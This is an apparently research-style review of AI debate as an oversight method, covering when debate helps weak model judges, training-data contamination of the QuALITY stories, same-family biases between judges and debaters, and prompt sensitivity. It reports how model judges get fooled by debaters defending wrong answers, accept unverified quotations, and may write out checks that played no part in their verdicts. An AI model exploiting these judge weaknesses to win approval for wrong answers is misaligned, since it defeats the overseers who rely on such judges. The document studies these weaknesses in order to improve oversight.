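In the pairings where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected stayed about the same. The extra text and computation don't seem to explain this, because on the code problems, adding a second independent consultant brought no detectable improvement for one Qwen pairing and made the other worse.

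Debate's gain over consultancy depended heavily on how good the judge was without a critic. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, macro-F1 in debate barely changed, from 0.833 to 0.837. In consultancy it rose from 0.692 to 0.805, so the gain shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. A simpler prompt for the original judge also roughly halved the gain, again mainly by raising the consultancy score.

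### When does debate help?

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic offers a "usable advantage", which requires that the critic be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and that the judge check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In both pairings without a gain, the critic was about as good as the judge at this task. Those judges also checked less once a critic was present. Among the gpt-oss judge's correct verdicts, the share involving independent checking fell from 67–82% in consultancies to 16–31% in debates.

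*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a summary of the same experiments by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, gives an example of each outcome. In one problem, the program had to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The proposer's solution rejected only values of *s* below *n*, but the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the Qwen judge approved the solution. After a critic explained the error, the judge tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, saw that the sum must be at least 5, and rejected the solution. In another problem, a critic correctly warned that the code failed when *n* = 0, but the gpt-oss judge dismissed the warning by citing a special case that the code didn't contain.

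The proposed condition is plausible and close to common sense. If the critic classifies better than the judge, and the judge makes good use of what the critic writes, the judge should improve. The rerun with a stronger judge also fits this condition, since the critic's lead narrowed and the gain shrank.

But five pairings can't establish it. A ranking of the pairings by a quantity unrelated to debate would put the three that gained in the top three places one time in ten. Elasky and colleagues also considered the judge's raw ability and the debater's lead in checking over solving, and neither predicted the split. With three independent candidate predictors, the chance that at least one would fit by luck is about 27%.

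The five results also can't separate the possible explanations for the gain. Both parts of the condition failed in the same two pairings, so we can't tell from the data whether both are needed. The three pairings that gained were also the most capable, and they included both logic pairings but only one of the three code pairings. The paper's summary says instead that the judge must be above some threshold of capability, which also fits all five results. A better test would measure the critic's lead in eight new pairings and predict in advance which four will gain. The chance of getting all eight right by luck would be 1 in 70.

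### Better judging or better retrieval?

In hidden-passage experiments, debate can raise accuracy just by showing the judge the right quotations. Khan and colleagues tested this with GPT-4-Turbo as both judge and debater. The judge was most accurate when it saw only quotations, less accurate when it saw both quotations and arguments, and least accurate when it saw only arguments. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiments because arguments are more natural for human readers. Human judges may also have relied mainly on the quotations, since 13 of the 16 who answered a survey said they did.

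This suggests that retrieval accounts for most of the hidden-passage gain, at least for model judges. The opponent can still help, because each debater has a reason to find passages that the other would prefer to leave out, while a lone consultant has no rival to do this. These experiments don't show that the judge became better at following an argument or spotting a flaw, which supervising a more capable reasoner would require.

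Results on debate length also suggest that judges gain little from seeing claims refuted. Debaters give their opening arguments simultaneously, so refutation can begin only in the second round. If it helped judges much, longer debates should produce better results. But Khan and colleagues' model judges did best after one or two rounds, and Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three.

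The programming and logic results are the best evidence that debate can improve judging itself, because the judge already had the whole problem and retrieval couldn't help. There too, later rebuttals added no measurable benefit beyond that of the critic's first message. But that first message was already a reply to a solution, so it could expose a flaw immediately.

Even this improvement might partly come from the judge deferring to the critic. In the three pairings that gained, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's, as would also happen if the judge simply copied the critic's verdict. Elasky and colleagues point to the high rate of checking in these judges' written explanations, but a model can write out a check that had no influence on its decision. Showing the judge the critic's verdict without the reasons would help separate deference from the effect of the reasons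 themselves. If macro-F1 rose just as much, the gain would come from a more accurate second opinion, and the argument would add little.

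## Whether the judge model already knows the stories

All the hidden-passage results assume that the judge doesn't know the story. This is a safe assumption for people. Before 91% of the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the human judge gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. The assumption is less safe for language models, because the QuALITY stories are on Project Gutenberg and developers train models on huge collections of web text. Michael and colleagues thought GPT-4 had probably seen the stories in training. This didn't affect their own study, where GPT-4 only debated and had the full text, but they warned that a model judge in later studies might answer from memory instead of relying on the debate.

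Researchers call the presence of test material in a model's training data *contamination*. Its effect on a debate experiment depends on when the judge model recalls that material.

### Memory can shrink the gain or inflate it

Suppose a judge with no memory of the stories would be right 50% of the time unaided, 55% with consultancy and 70% with debate. Now suppose the judge can instead recall the answers to 20% of the questions, either always or only after reading some quotations.

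| What the judge remembers | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's gain over unaided | Debate's gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 55% | 70% | 20 points | 15 points |
| 20% of answers, in every condition | 60% | 64% | 76% | 16 points | 12 points |
| 20% of answers, only after reading quotations | 50% | 64% | 76% | 26 points | 12 points |

If the judge has memorized a share *k* of the answers in every condition, the measured gain from debate is (1 − *k*) times the true gain, so contamination makes debate look less useful than it is. The share of the gap recovered doesn't change, because the gain and the gap shrink by the same factor.

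The last row is the worrying one because the judge model may not recall the story from a bare question such as "Why did Syme accept the mission with Tate?" but might recall it from two or three paragraphs of the original prose. Its accuracy without debate then stays at chance, and the researchers credit debate with answers that the judge recalled. The comparison with consultancy is safer, since consultants quote the story too.

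In a 2024 online discussion of Google DeepMind's safety research, a reader asked whether Kenton and colleagues had checked for overlap between their test questions and the judges' training data. The reader was considering repeating their experiments with Llama, Meta's family of open models. A member of the team doubted that anyone had checked in depth, said the check would be hard to do, and hoped that any leakage would affect all the protocols to a similar extent. The reader then suggested that leakage might explain why debate had shown no clear advantage over unaided judges. The team member replied that the effect couldn't be large, because no protocol came close to 100% accuracy, and suspected that the prompts were a bigger source of bias.

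The reply is right about the reader's specific suggestion. For memory to shrink a true gain of 10 points to 2, the judge would need to have memorized 80% of the answers, and it would then score about 90% even if it guessed the rest. But contamination can still distort results when accuracy is well below 100%. Every score in the table above is 76% or lower, yet the measured gain over the unaided baseline is off by 4 points in one case and 6 in the other. Leakage also affects protocols differently if the judge needs quotations to recall what it memorized.

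### What the unaided baseline can detect

Khan and colleagues tested an unaided model judge partly to check whether the judges' training data contained the test material. The model scored 48%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With only 47 questions, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 34% to 62%. A judge that knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest scores 50% + *k*/2, so a true accuracy of 62% would mean that it knew about a quarter of them. The result therefore rules out widespread memorisation but not a moderate amount.

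The separate set of 400 questions narrows the interval to about 5 points either way. Khan and colleagues plot the unaided result for that set, and one can estimate it roughly from other numbers in their text. Taking the majority of several verdicts reduced errors in debate by 4 points, or 19%, so a single verdict must have been wrong about 21% of the time. Debate accuracy was therefore about 79%, and debate recovered about 60% of the gap between unaided and full-text accuracy. If full-text accuracy was 92.5%, as on the smaller set, unaided accuracy was about 59%. Rounding in the published numbers allows anything from roughly 50% to 66%, so this estimate alone can't show that the judge beat chance. But Khan and colleagues also write that the baselines on this set rose with the strength of the judge model. If that includes the unaided baseline, the strongest judge was probably doing better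 than guessing, since accuracy from guessing wouldn't rise with model strength.

A score above 50% still wouldn't prove that the stories were in the judge's training data. People who almost certainly hadn't read the stories scored 60% unaided on other questions, so the wording of the answers may hint at which one is correct.

Consultancy provides a better check on memories triggered by quotations. With a lone consultant quoting the story, the model judge was right only 54% of the time. If it would have scored 50% without any memory of the story, recognition can have supplied the answer in only about 8% of cases. Without that recognition, debate accuracy would fall from 75.6% to about 73%. Sampling error makes this less reassuring. If the two consultancies on each question are treated as independent, the data are also compatible with a consultancy accuracy of 64%. The judge would then have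 recognised 28% of the answers, and debate accuracy without recognition would be about 66%, which is still 18 points above the unaided score.

The argument depends on a judge using its memory equally in both protocols, which may not be true. Khan and colleagues found that their model judges sometimes accepted quotations that the software had labelled as unverified. Such a judge might disregard a faint memory of the story when a consultant contradicts it, but use the same memory to decide between two debaters. In that case, contamination would inflate debate's advantage over consultancy as well.

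Contamination can affect the size of the gain with model judges and any conclusion drawn from comparing those models, but it can't explain why debate helped people.

### How much fiction do models remember?

There is good evidence that short passages can trigger a model's memory of a book. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) took passages of 40 to 60 tokens from 571 works of fiction. They hid the only name in each passage, which was a character's, and asked the model to fill it in. Always guessing "Mary" would be right 0.6% of the time, and one of the researchers, working from the passages alone, got none right. GPT-4 was right 24.4% of the time on novels published before 1923, whose texts are on Project Gutenberg, and 23.5% of the time on science fiction and fantasy.

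These averages probably overstate how well GPT-4 has memorised the stories in QuALITY. In the sample, GPT-4 scored highest on famous books, such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* (98%) and the first *Harry Potter* novel (76%). Among books published before 1928, its score was strongly correlated with the number of Google results for phrases from the book (a rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 would mean identical rankings), but the correlation was only 0.37 for later books. Few people quote or discuss a minor science-fiction story from the 1950s, so a model has had fewer chances to memorise it.

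ChatGPT, the weaker of the two models in that test, was right on only 7.2% of the passages from the older novels. This makes it harder to interpret another finding from Khan and colleagues, that stronger judge models are more accurate in debates. Stronger models are presumably better at weighing arguments, but they may also have memorized more of the stories, and comparing their accuracy can't separate the two effects.

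Remembering a name is also easier than answering a question about the plot. In *NovelQA* (2024), a test built on novels of more than 200,000 tokens, GPT-4 answered 60.9% of multiple-choice questions correctly without the text, and Claude 2.1 answered 51.8%. When the models had to write the answers themselves, GPT-4 got 34.3% right and Claude 2.1 got 22.4%. The written answers are better evidence of memory, because a model can't get them right by picking the most plausible option.

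The most direct evidence on QuALITY comes from *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024), in which Yang, Band and colleagues wanted to teach a model the contents of a small collection of texts. They needed texts that existing models didn't already know well, so they chose the 265 articles and stories in QuALITY and tested several models on 4,609 questions about them. The prompt gave each text's title and author, and each question had four possible answers, so blind guessing would score 25%.

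| Model | Without the text | With the text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 51.3% | 86.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 44.8% | 72.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.5% | – |

*A dash marks a condition without a comparable figure.*

Yang and colleagues concluded that QuALITY was obscure enough for their purpose because scores improved so much with the text. That is reasonable, but the scores without the text are still well above chance. A model that knew some of the answers and guessed blindly at the rest would need to know 35% of them to score 51.3%. This is an upper limit on memory, since common sense can rule out some wrong answers. The same formula would suggest that the unaided people who scored 60% when choosing between two answers knew 20% of them.

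The questions also differ from those in the debate experiments, since they include easy ones and some about magazine journalism, where general knowledge helps. Khan and colleagues used only hard questions about fiction, with a tempting wrong answer, and didn't give the unaided judge the title. Any of these differences could explain why their judge did no better than chance. Rerunning their baseline with the title and author added would be easy.

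A model trained on a story can't necessarily answer questions about it. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B further on the QuALITY texts, its score on questions answered without the text fell slightly. They then had GPT-4 write 455 million tokens about the people, places and ideas in those texts, about 350 times the length of the originals. Training on this new text raised the score from 39.5% to 56.2%. A model of this size apparently needs to meet the same facts in many different wordings before it can answer questions about them, and obscure stories rarely get retold. Larger models may need less repetition, so the result is only limited evidence that a judge like GPT-4-Turbo doesn't know the stories.

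A low unaided score for GPT-4-Turbo in early 2024 doesn't carry over to a model from 2026, so every new judge needs its own check. Yang and colleagues published their 455 million tokens online, so retellings of the QuALITY stories are now available in the form that worked best for teaching them to a model. The questions are also public, with the correct answers marked, as are transcripts of many debates about them. A model trained on any of this might have learned the answers without learning the stories. Researchers still use QuALITY for debates, for example in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025).

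### Controls that would settle the question

Unpublished stories would be the cleanest solution. Replacing the 47 stories in the main test by Khan and colleagues would take about 250,000 words of new fiction, plus questions and several readers to check the answers. The researchers would also have to keep the stories and transcripts private afterwards, or later models might train on them. No published debate study appears to have used newly written or altered stories. Carro and colleagues wrote new claims for their debates, but the claims were about real scientific and technical developments that may have been in the judge models' training data. Some of those models were about 85% accurate before the debates.

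Editing existing stories takes less work than writing new ones. Changing the characters' names probably wouldn't be enough, because GPT-4 recognised many of the passages used by Chang and colleagues even though they contained no names apart from the one it had to guess. Changing the plot so that the wrong answer becomes the right one would be much more informative. In the story about Eddie's search for uranium, an editor could move the physics lesson from dinner to the hike and cut the failed prospecting. A judge that follows the debate would then choose the answer about isotopes, while a judge that relies on memory would choose the original answer.

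This design even gives an estimate of how often memory decides the verdict. Let *m* be the share of questions on which the judge follows its memory, and *d* its accuracy on the others. Then

accuracy with original stories = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *d*

accuracy with altered stories = (1 − *m*) × *d*

The difference in accuracy between the two versions is *m*, provided that the edits leave the questions equally hard. With 400 questions in each version and accuracy near 76%, the 95% interval for *m* would extend about 6 percentage points either way. With 47 questions, it would extend about 17 points, so the larger set is worth the extra editing.

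Showing the judge quotations without arguments is an even easier test, but it doesn't settle whether the judge already knows the stories. Khan and colleagues found higher accuracy with quotations alone, which fits equally well with the quotations triggering memories or containing the answer. *L-Eval* reports that most QuALITY questions can be solved by extracting paragraphs from the story.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the judge a few paragraphs from elsewhere in the same story that don't help answer the question. If accuracy rises above the unaided baseline, the paragraphs must have helped the judge recall text from its training. The test needs no new stories or debates. With 400 questions, it would have about 80% power to detect a rise of 10 percentage points, the rise expected if the judge recalled a fifth of the answers.

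Researchers can also record each judge's belief before the debate, as Carro and colleagues did. Unlike an average baseline, this shows which questions the judge could already answer, so researchers can check whether debate helps on the rest. Dropping every question the judge got right would also remove lucky guesses, because a judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time. Asking each question several times, with the answers in both orders, would help distinguish knowledge from luck. But asking before the debate can't detect memories that only the quotations bring back, so this control works best together with the unrelated paragraphs.

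## Judges and debaters from the same model family

A judge model that has never seen the stories may still be too similar to the debaters. In the main model-judge results from Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo wrote the arguments for both sides, chose the most persuasive drafts and judged the debate. Elasky and colleagues paired every judge with debaters from its own developer and didn't mention this in their limitations section. Kenton and colleagues used a Google model as the debater, and three of their four judges were also Google models.

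Using judges and debaters from the same model family could distort the results in three ways. The judge may favour text written by itself or a closely related model, which researchers call self-preference. The judge and debaters may have shared blind spots and miss the same errors. There may also be matched selection, in which the model that picks the arguments has the same preferences as the judge and so picks arguments that suit the judge.

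### Self-preference

In most of these experiments, both debaters are copies of one model. A judge that favors this model's writing will favor it on both sides, so the preference should largely cancel out, as Khan and colleagues note. It may not cancel fully if the model writes differently when defending an answer it believes is wrong, because the judge might then find the truthful side's writing more familiar.

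Consultancy has no second speaker to cancel the preference. Suppose a judge accepts 75% of truthful consultants' answers and 55% of lying consultants' answers, which gives an accuracy of 60%. If self-preference makes it accept half of the answers it would otherwise have rejected, those rates rise to 87.5% and 77.5%, and accuracy falls to 55%. In general, if self-preference overturns a share *s* of the judge's rejections,

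accuracy in consultancy = 50% + (1 − *s*) × (accuracy without self-preference − 50%)

Accuracy in debate stays the same, so debate's advantage over consultancy grows by 5 points in this example. Self-preference could therefore partly explain why GPT-4-Turbo scored only 54% with consultants that were copies of itself. It could also inflate the gains that Elasky and colleagues report, because their consultancy condition has only a proposer, which comes from the judge's own family.

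A shared model family can't fully explain debate's advantage over consultancy. Khan and colleagues had four models, including Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, judge GPT-4-Turbo's arguments on their set of 400 questions. Debate beat consultancy with all four judges.

A tournament in the same study is a more direct test. Its 20 debaters were all versions of four models, and each played four matches on 291 questions, arguing both sides of every question. GPT-4-Turbo judged the matches, and Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 later judged the same transcripts. Six matches set a version of GPT-4-Turbo against a version of Claude 2.1. If the judges had favoured their own family, the GPT-4-Turbo debaters should have won more often with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge than with Claude 2.1. They won 53% of the time with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and 55% with Claude 2.1.

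Matched selection could have hidden some self-preference here, since GPT-4-Turbo also selected the Claude debaters' arguments. But one of the six matches used no selection on either side and shows the same pattern. GPT-4-Turbo won 58% of those debates when it was the judge and 61% when Claude 2.1 was. Khan and colleagues also saw no clear sign that judges ranked debaters from their own family higher.

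### Arguments chosen to suit the judge

Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo to select the debaters' arguments. They showed it each draft next to a placeholder opponent, who wrote only that its own answer was the best choice, and kept the draft that made GPT-4-Turbo most likely to choose the debater's answer. When GPT-4-Turbo is also the judge, every argument it sees has already been selected for its effect on that same model.

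Both debaters get this help, but the effects don't cancel, because one side may gain more from a choice of drafts. In debates, selection helped the side with the correct answer more, and accuracy rose, but in consultancy it helped lying consultants more, and accuracy fell as the number of drafts increased. Matched selection may therefore have widened the 22-point gap between debate and consultancy. The gap was 10 points for human judges, who read arguments selected by GPT-4-Turbo and not tailored to them. But people differ from model judges in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from selection.

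Khan and colleagues tested the effect of using the same model to judge debates and select the debaters' arguments. They kept GPT-4-Turbo as the judge but had GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that turns a model into an assistant, select the arguments. The judge was less accurate, and its accuracy rose less clearly with debater strength than before. The researchers attributed this to the two models' different preferences.

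GPT-4-Base may also just be a poor selector. It preferred the first answer so strongly that it chose it every time in a related test. The measure of debater strength may also be inaccurate, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge. They reused ratings from debates in which GPT-4-Turbo had selected the arguments, and a debater's strength may change when another model selects them. Errors in the ratings would make even a true relationship look weaker.

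The tournament rankings are also consistent with an effect of matching. The version of Claude 2.1 that used the best of 16 drafts ranked fourth with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, seventh with Claude 2.1 and eighth with GPT-3.5. Khan and colleagues suggest that its arguments, which GPT-4-Turbo had selected, appealed less to the other two judges.

Accuracy rose with debater strength for all three judges, including Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, which judged arguments that a different model had selected. The broader finding therefore doesn't depend on using the same model to select and judge the arguments. The rise comes partly from differences between the debaters' underlying models, which affected persuasiveness more than the selection method did.

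Whether matched selection is a flaw depends on what the experiment is meant to measure. Debaters trained on a judge's verdicts would learn to persuade that judge, and matched selection roughly approximates this without the training. But accuracy under matched selection doesn't reliably show how well the same arguments would inform anyone else.

### Shared blind spots

Suppose the opponent and the judge each miss 20% of a debater's false claims. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 4%. The figure is higher if they tend to miss the same claims.

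A measure called error consistency shows how much two models' mistakes overlap:

*k* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each 80% accurate would agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of items, and both would be wrong on 4%. If they agree on 84%, *k* is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5, and both are wrong on 12%. Three times as many false claims would then get past both the opponent and the judge. Swapping the debaters' sides doesn't help, because they are copies of the same model and have the same gaps.

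When the judge and debaters share blind spots, debate's measured accuracy falls, because checking the judge's verdicts against the answer key reveals the resulting errors. Experiments that use models from the same family may therefore underestimate how well debate would work with an unrelated judge. In training without an answer key, however, nobody would notice that the judge had rewarded a false claim.

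Choosing a judge from another developer may not help much, because strong models apparently make similar mistakes even when different companies build them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random picks among the wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. Part of the difference probably arises because some wrong answers are more tempting than others to any model. Having the same developer raised agreement by only 2.2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by about 5.5. In a second comparison, of 349 models, a shared developer raised agreement by 6.6 points and a shared base architecture added another 7.6.

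In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber et al. (2025) had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. They measured similarity with an extension of error consistency that also accounts for which wrong answers the models choose and how confident they are. Judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, even after controlling for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test.

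A judge that would give the same wrong answer as a debater from its own model family will mark that answer as right. Some researchers would call this self-preference, but the shared error is enough to explain it. The results also apply more directly to consultancy than to debate, because no opponent could point out mistakes.

Goel and colleagues' work suggests one way to improve debate. When they trained strong models on weaker models' labels, the strong model gained more if the two made different mistakes. A critic might likewise help a judge of equal accuracy if it catches errors the judge misses. In both pairings where Elasky and colleagues found no gain, the critic was about as accurate as the judge and came from the same model family. A critic from another developer might have helped those judges if they checked its claims.

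Asking one model several times is not a substitute for asking different models. If Khan and colleagues' judge was about 79% accurate in debates and its mistakes were independent, a majority of three verdicts would be right 89% of the time. But voting added only 4 points in debates and slightly lowered accuracy in consultancy.

Carro and colleagues found a benefit from mixing models when judges discussed a debate before their final verdict. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from five models, but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The difference between the two changes was significant (*p* < 0.001). The researchers also gave the judges in the mixed panels different demographic personas, so the improvement might not come from the mix of models.

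### One debater before judges from several developers

Carro and colleagues showed their Claude Opus 4.5 debates to model judges from several developers, and again recorded each judge's verdict before and after.

| Judge | Developer | Before | After | Change in points | *p*, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 85.26% | 78.95% | −6.3 | 0.068 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 84.85% | 90.40% | +5.6 | 0.044 |
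| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 86.36% | 84.85% | −1.5 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 92.93% | 95.96% | +3.0 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 91.84% | 91.33% | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Google | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 | < 0.01 |

*Two other small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, also became less accurate, but not significantly.*

Only the GPT-5.2 gain and the Gemma loss are significant after correction. But the evidence that debate harmed Claude Sonnet 4 is nearly as strong as the evidence that it helped GPT-5.2. The published percentages imply that Claude Sonnet 4 switched from right to wrong 17 times and from wrong to right 5 times, which gives *p* = 0.017 before correction, compared with probably about 0.007 for GPT-5.2. Both calculations treat all verdicts as independent, but each judge saw every pair of claims twice, with the arguments in a different order.

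The two judges almost certainly responded differently to the debates. Their changes in accuracy differ by about 12 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 18. Even if the second verdict on each pair of claims added no information, the interval would still be about 3 to 20.

Self-preference is unlikely to explain the drop in Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, because Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the same family, wrote both sides of the debate. Shared blind spots could explain the drop, but so could almost any other difference between the judges. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only judge from Anthropic, and among the five large commercial models it would come last by chance one time in five. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell far more, although it is from a different model family than the debater.

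Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close in ability to the debater to learn much from it, while the small open models are too weak to evaluate its arguments. They didn't vary the gap in ability directly. Their explanation doesn't fit GPT-5.2 very well, since that model is newer than Claude Sonnet 4 and started with almost the same accuracy, yet it improved.

The pattern also changed when the researchers instructed judges to start with a true or a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy then rose by about 10 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7 for GPT-4o, but by only 1 for GPT-5.2. Like Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 became more accurate when it started with a true belief and less accurate with a false one. A fixed effect of model family would not produce such a reversal, although the results may reflect how faithfully each model plays a role more than how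 it weighs evidence.

Claude Sonnet 4 was also the only model that judged consultancies. Its accuracy fell there too, which could mean that it accepts arguments from its own model family too readily, or that it accepts arguments from any source too readily. Running the same consultancies with GPT-5.2 as the judge would help separate these explanations at little cost.

### Position, length and overconfidence

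Judges also have biases that don't depend on who is debating. Among Khan and colleagues' model judges, GPT-3.5 had the strongest preference for answers in certain positions, but even GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when the answers were swapped and was still more than 98% confident.

Averaging over both orders, the usual correction, prevents a judge from scoring well just because the correct answer is often in its favourite position, but it doesn't restore the verdicts that position decided. If position decides a share *b* of the verdicts, and the judge's accuracy on the others is *a*,

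measured accuracy = (1 − *b*) × *a* + *b*/2

If a judge chooses by position in 20% of cases and is 90% accurate in the rest, its measured accuracy, averaged over both answer orders, is 82%. A judge that relies on position more in one protocol than in another will therefore distort the comparison even after averaging.

Model judges also prefer longer arguments. In a small tournament, Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, and the ratings rose with length. For the main experiments they asked debaters for 100 words and rejected drafts outside a range of 70 to 150, which still allows one argument to be twice as long as another. Differences in length matter most in matches between different models, since GPT-4-Turbo kept closer to the target than the others, and less when a model debates itself, because both sides have the same habits.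 Carro and colleagues told their debaters to stay within 100 words per turn.

Using the same model to select drafts and judge the debate can amplify these biases. If GPT-4-Turbo rates longer arguments more highly, it will tend to select longer drafts and then rate them more highly as the judge.

The model judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment were also overconfident, while human judges were underconfident. Overconfidence doesn't affect the headline accuracy results, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to discard doubtful verdicts. In consultancy, even GPT-4-Turbo's most confident verdicts were not very accurate. Its verdicts in debate were more accurate at every confidence threshold.

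### Separating family from ability

To measure the effect of family, researchers need every judge to judge every debater. Suppose four developers each supply one debater and one judge, which makes 16 combinations. A simple model of the results is

accuracy = average + judge effect + debater effect + *f*

where *f* applies only when the judge and the debater come from the same developer. Each judge appears once with its own family and three times with others, and so does each debater. Subtracting the average accuracy of the 12 mixed combinations from that of the 4 same-family combinations therefore cancels the judge and debater effects and leaves *f*.

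If accuracy is around 80% and verdicts are independent, detecting a family effect of 3 points with 80% power takes about 465 questions per combination. The full design needs about 7,400 verdicts but only 1,860 debates, because all four judges can read the same transcripts. Researchers should repeat the experiment with consultancy, where self-preference does not cancel. The difference between *f* in debate and *f* in consultancy would show how much family ties inflate or reduce the reported gain.

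Elasky and colleagues tested only same-family combinations, so they can't estimate *f*. Carro and colleagues used several judges but only one debater, so the effect of a judge sharing the debater's family can't be separated from the effects of the judge's other qualities. Khan and colleagues came closest, with GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 judging debates on 400 questions in which each of several models argued against itself. The combinations of GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 as debater and judge would give a first estimate of *f*, with a 95% interval of about ±4 points.

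GPT-4-Turbo selected the arguments in most of those debates, so a re-analysis should start with the versions that used no selection. A new experiment could also vary the selector. The debaters already write several drafts of each argument, so each judge model could choose from the same set. Comparing a judge's accuracy on arguments it selected with its accuracy on arguments another model selected would isolate the effect of using the same model as judge and selector. In later rounds, debaters reply to the selected arguments, so different selections would require new drafts. A one-round debate avoids this problem.

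## How far results depend on prompts and analysis choices

Judge accuracy can change with the model that selects the arguments or with a few words in the instructions. For example, concessions, in which a debater reveals that its answer is wrong, raise measured accuracy without any improvement in judging.

Models often concede debates because developers train them to be honest. Khan and colleagues found that debaters and consultants assigned the wrong answer often conceded even when explicitly told not to. The problem was worse on exam questions and maths problems, where it is hard to write a convincing case for a wrong answer. Partly for this reason, they recommend QuALITY, whose long stories usually contain quotations that seem to support either answer. Elasky and colleagues avoided the problem by letting both debaters choose their own positions.

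If a debater concedes in a share *c* of debates, and the judge's accuracy in the others is *a*, then

measured accuracy = *a* + *c*(1 − *a*)

Small changes in prompt wording can alter *c*. When Khan and colleagues reworded a small part of their consultant prompt, concessions appeared on an extra 3% of questions. Minor edits to the prompts for revising an argument after criticism also sometimes added 2% to 3%.

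An extra 3% of concessions distorts the results little on its own. Suppose a judge sees through 40% of lying consultants. If 3% of lying consultants concede, accuracy with them rises by 0.03 × 0.6, or 1.8 percentage points, and overall consultancy accuracy rises by half that. For concessions to explain the whole gap between 54% and 75.6% accuracy for model judges, debaters would have had to concede in about 47% of debates, and the researchers, who read many transcripts, would have noticed. But concessions in one debate in ten could produce an entire gain of 2 or 3 points.

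A concession normally leads the judge to the right verdict, so concessions by debaters make debate look better, and concessions by consultants make it look worse by comparison. The result therefore depends on which prompt produces more concessions. Khan and colleagues' review of 161 wrong verdicts can't show this, because it would miss most concessions. To find out, someone would have to read a sample of the debates and consultancies that judges got right.

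### Tuning prompts for wins

Khan and colleagues tried giving the debater assigned the wrong answer a separate prompt with tips on deception. Judge accuracy went up, but usually because that debater admitted it was defending the wrong answer. The researchers went back to using the same prompt for both sides and chose between prompts by how often the debater won, never by judge accuracy.

Choosing prompts by win rate instead of judge accuracy avoids rewarding debaters for conceding. Suppose a debater with prompt A wins 70% of its debates when it has the right answer and 40% when it has the wrong one, for an average of 55%. Prompt B is identical except that it causes the debater to concede a tenth of the wrong-side debates it would have won, which lowers its wrong-side win rate to 36% and its average to 53%. Judge accuracy is higher with prompt B because the concessions reveal the right answer,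 so a researcher would choose B when tuning for accuracy but A when tuning for wins. Counting wins also requires no answer key, so the method would still work on questions that nobody can answer.

This safeguard covers the debaters and consultants but not the judge. With the first judge prompts, the model judge gave as much weight to unverified quotations as to verified ones. Khan and colleagues found this by marking one side's quotations as "unverified" in the transcripts for 150 questions. Accuracy stayed about the same whichever side they marked. After they made the judge's instructions stricter, accuracy was high when the unverified quotations came from the side arguing for the wrong answer and low when they came from the other side.

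The new prompt was clearly an improvement, because a judge that ignores the labels lets debaters invent evidence. But the researchers needed the answer key to check it, so they were looking at accuracy while they developed the judge prompt. They also write that they matched the model that selects arguments to the judge model "to maximise debate accuracy", which means they chose part of the set-up by the outcome the experiment measures.

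Prompts also suit some models better than others. Khan and colleagues first tuned their debater prompts on Claude 2, found that some improvements disappeared on GPT-4, and eventually tuned on both families at once. In tournaments on 291 questions, a private space for planning made both Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo more persuasive. A message repeating the assigned answer helped Claude 2.1 noticeably by reducing concessions. A description of the judging criteria helped Claude 2.1 slightly and GPT-4-Turbo not at all.

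A single word in a prompt can affect what models extract from a text. When Kenton and colleagues adapted these prompts, they replaced "quote" with "passage" because models asked for quotes had looked for lines spoken by characters and extracted nothing from articles without characters.

### Two prompts for the same judge

Elasky and colleagues provide the best measurement of prompt sensitivity. Their original judge prompt for the programming problems required the judge to work through an example, treat the proposer's defence as biased, name a specific failing input before rejecting a solution, and lean towards approval when in doubt. The simpler version left out these four instructions.

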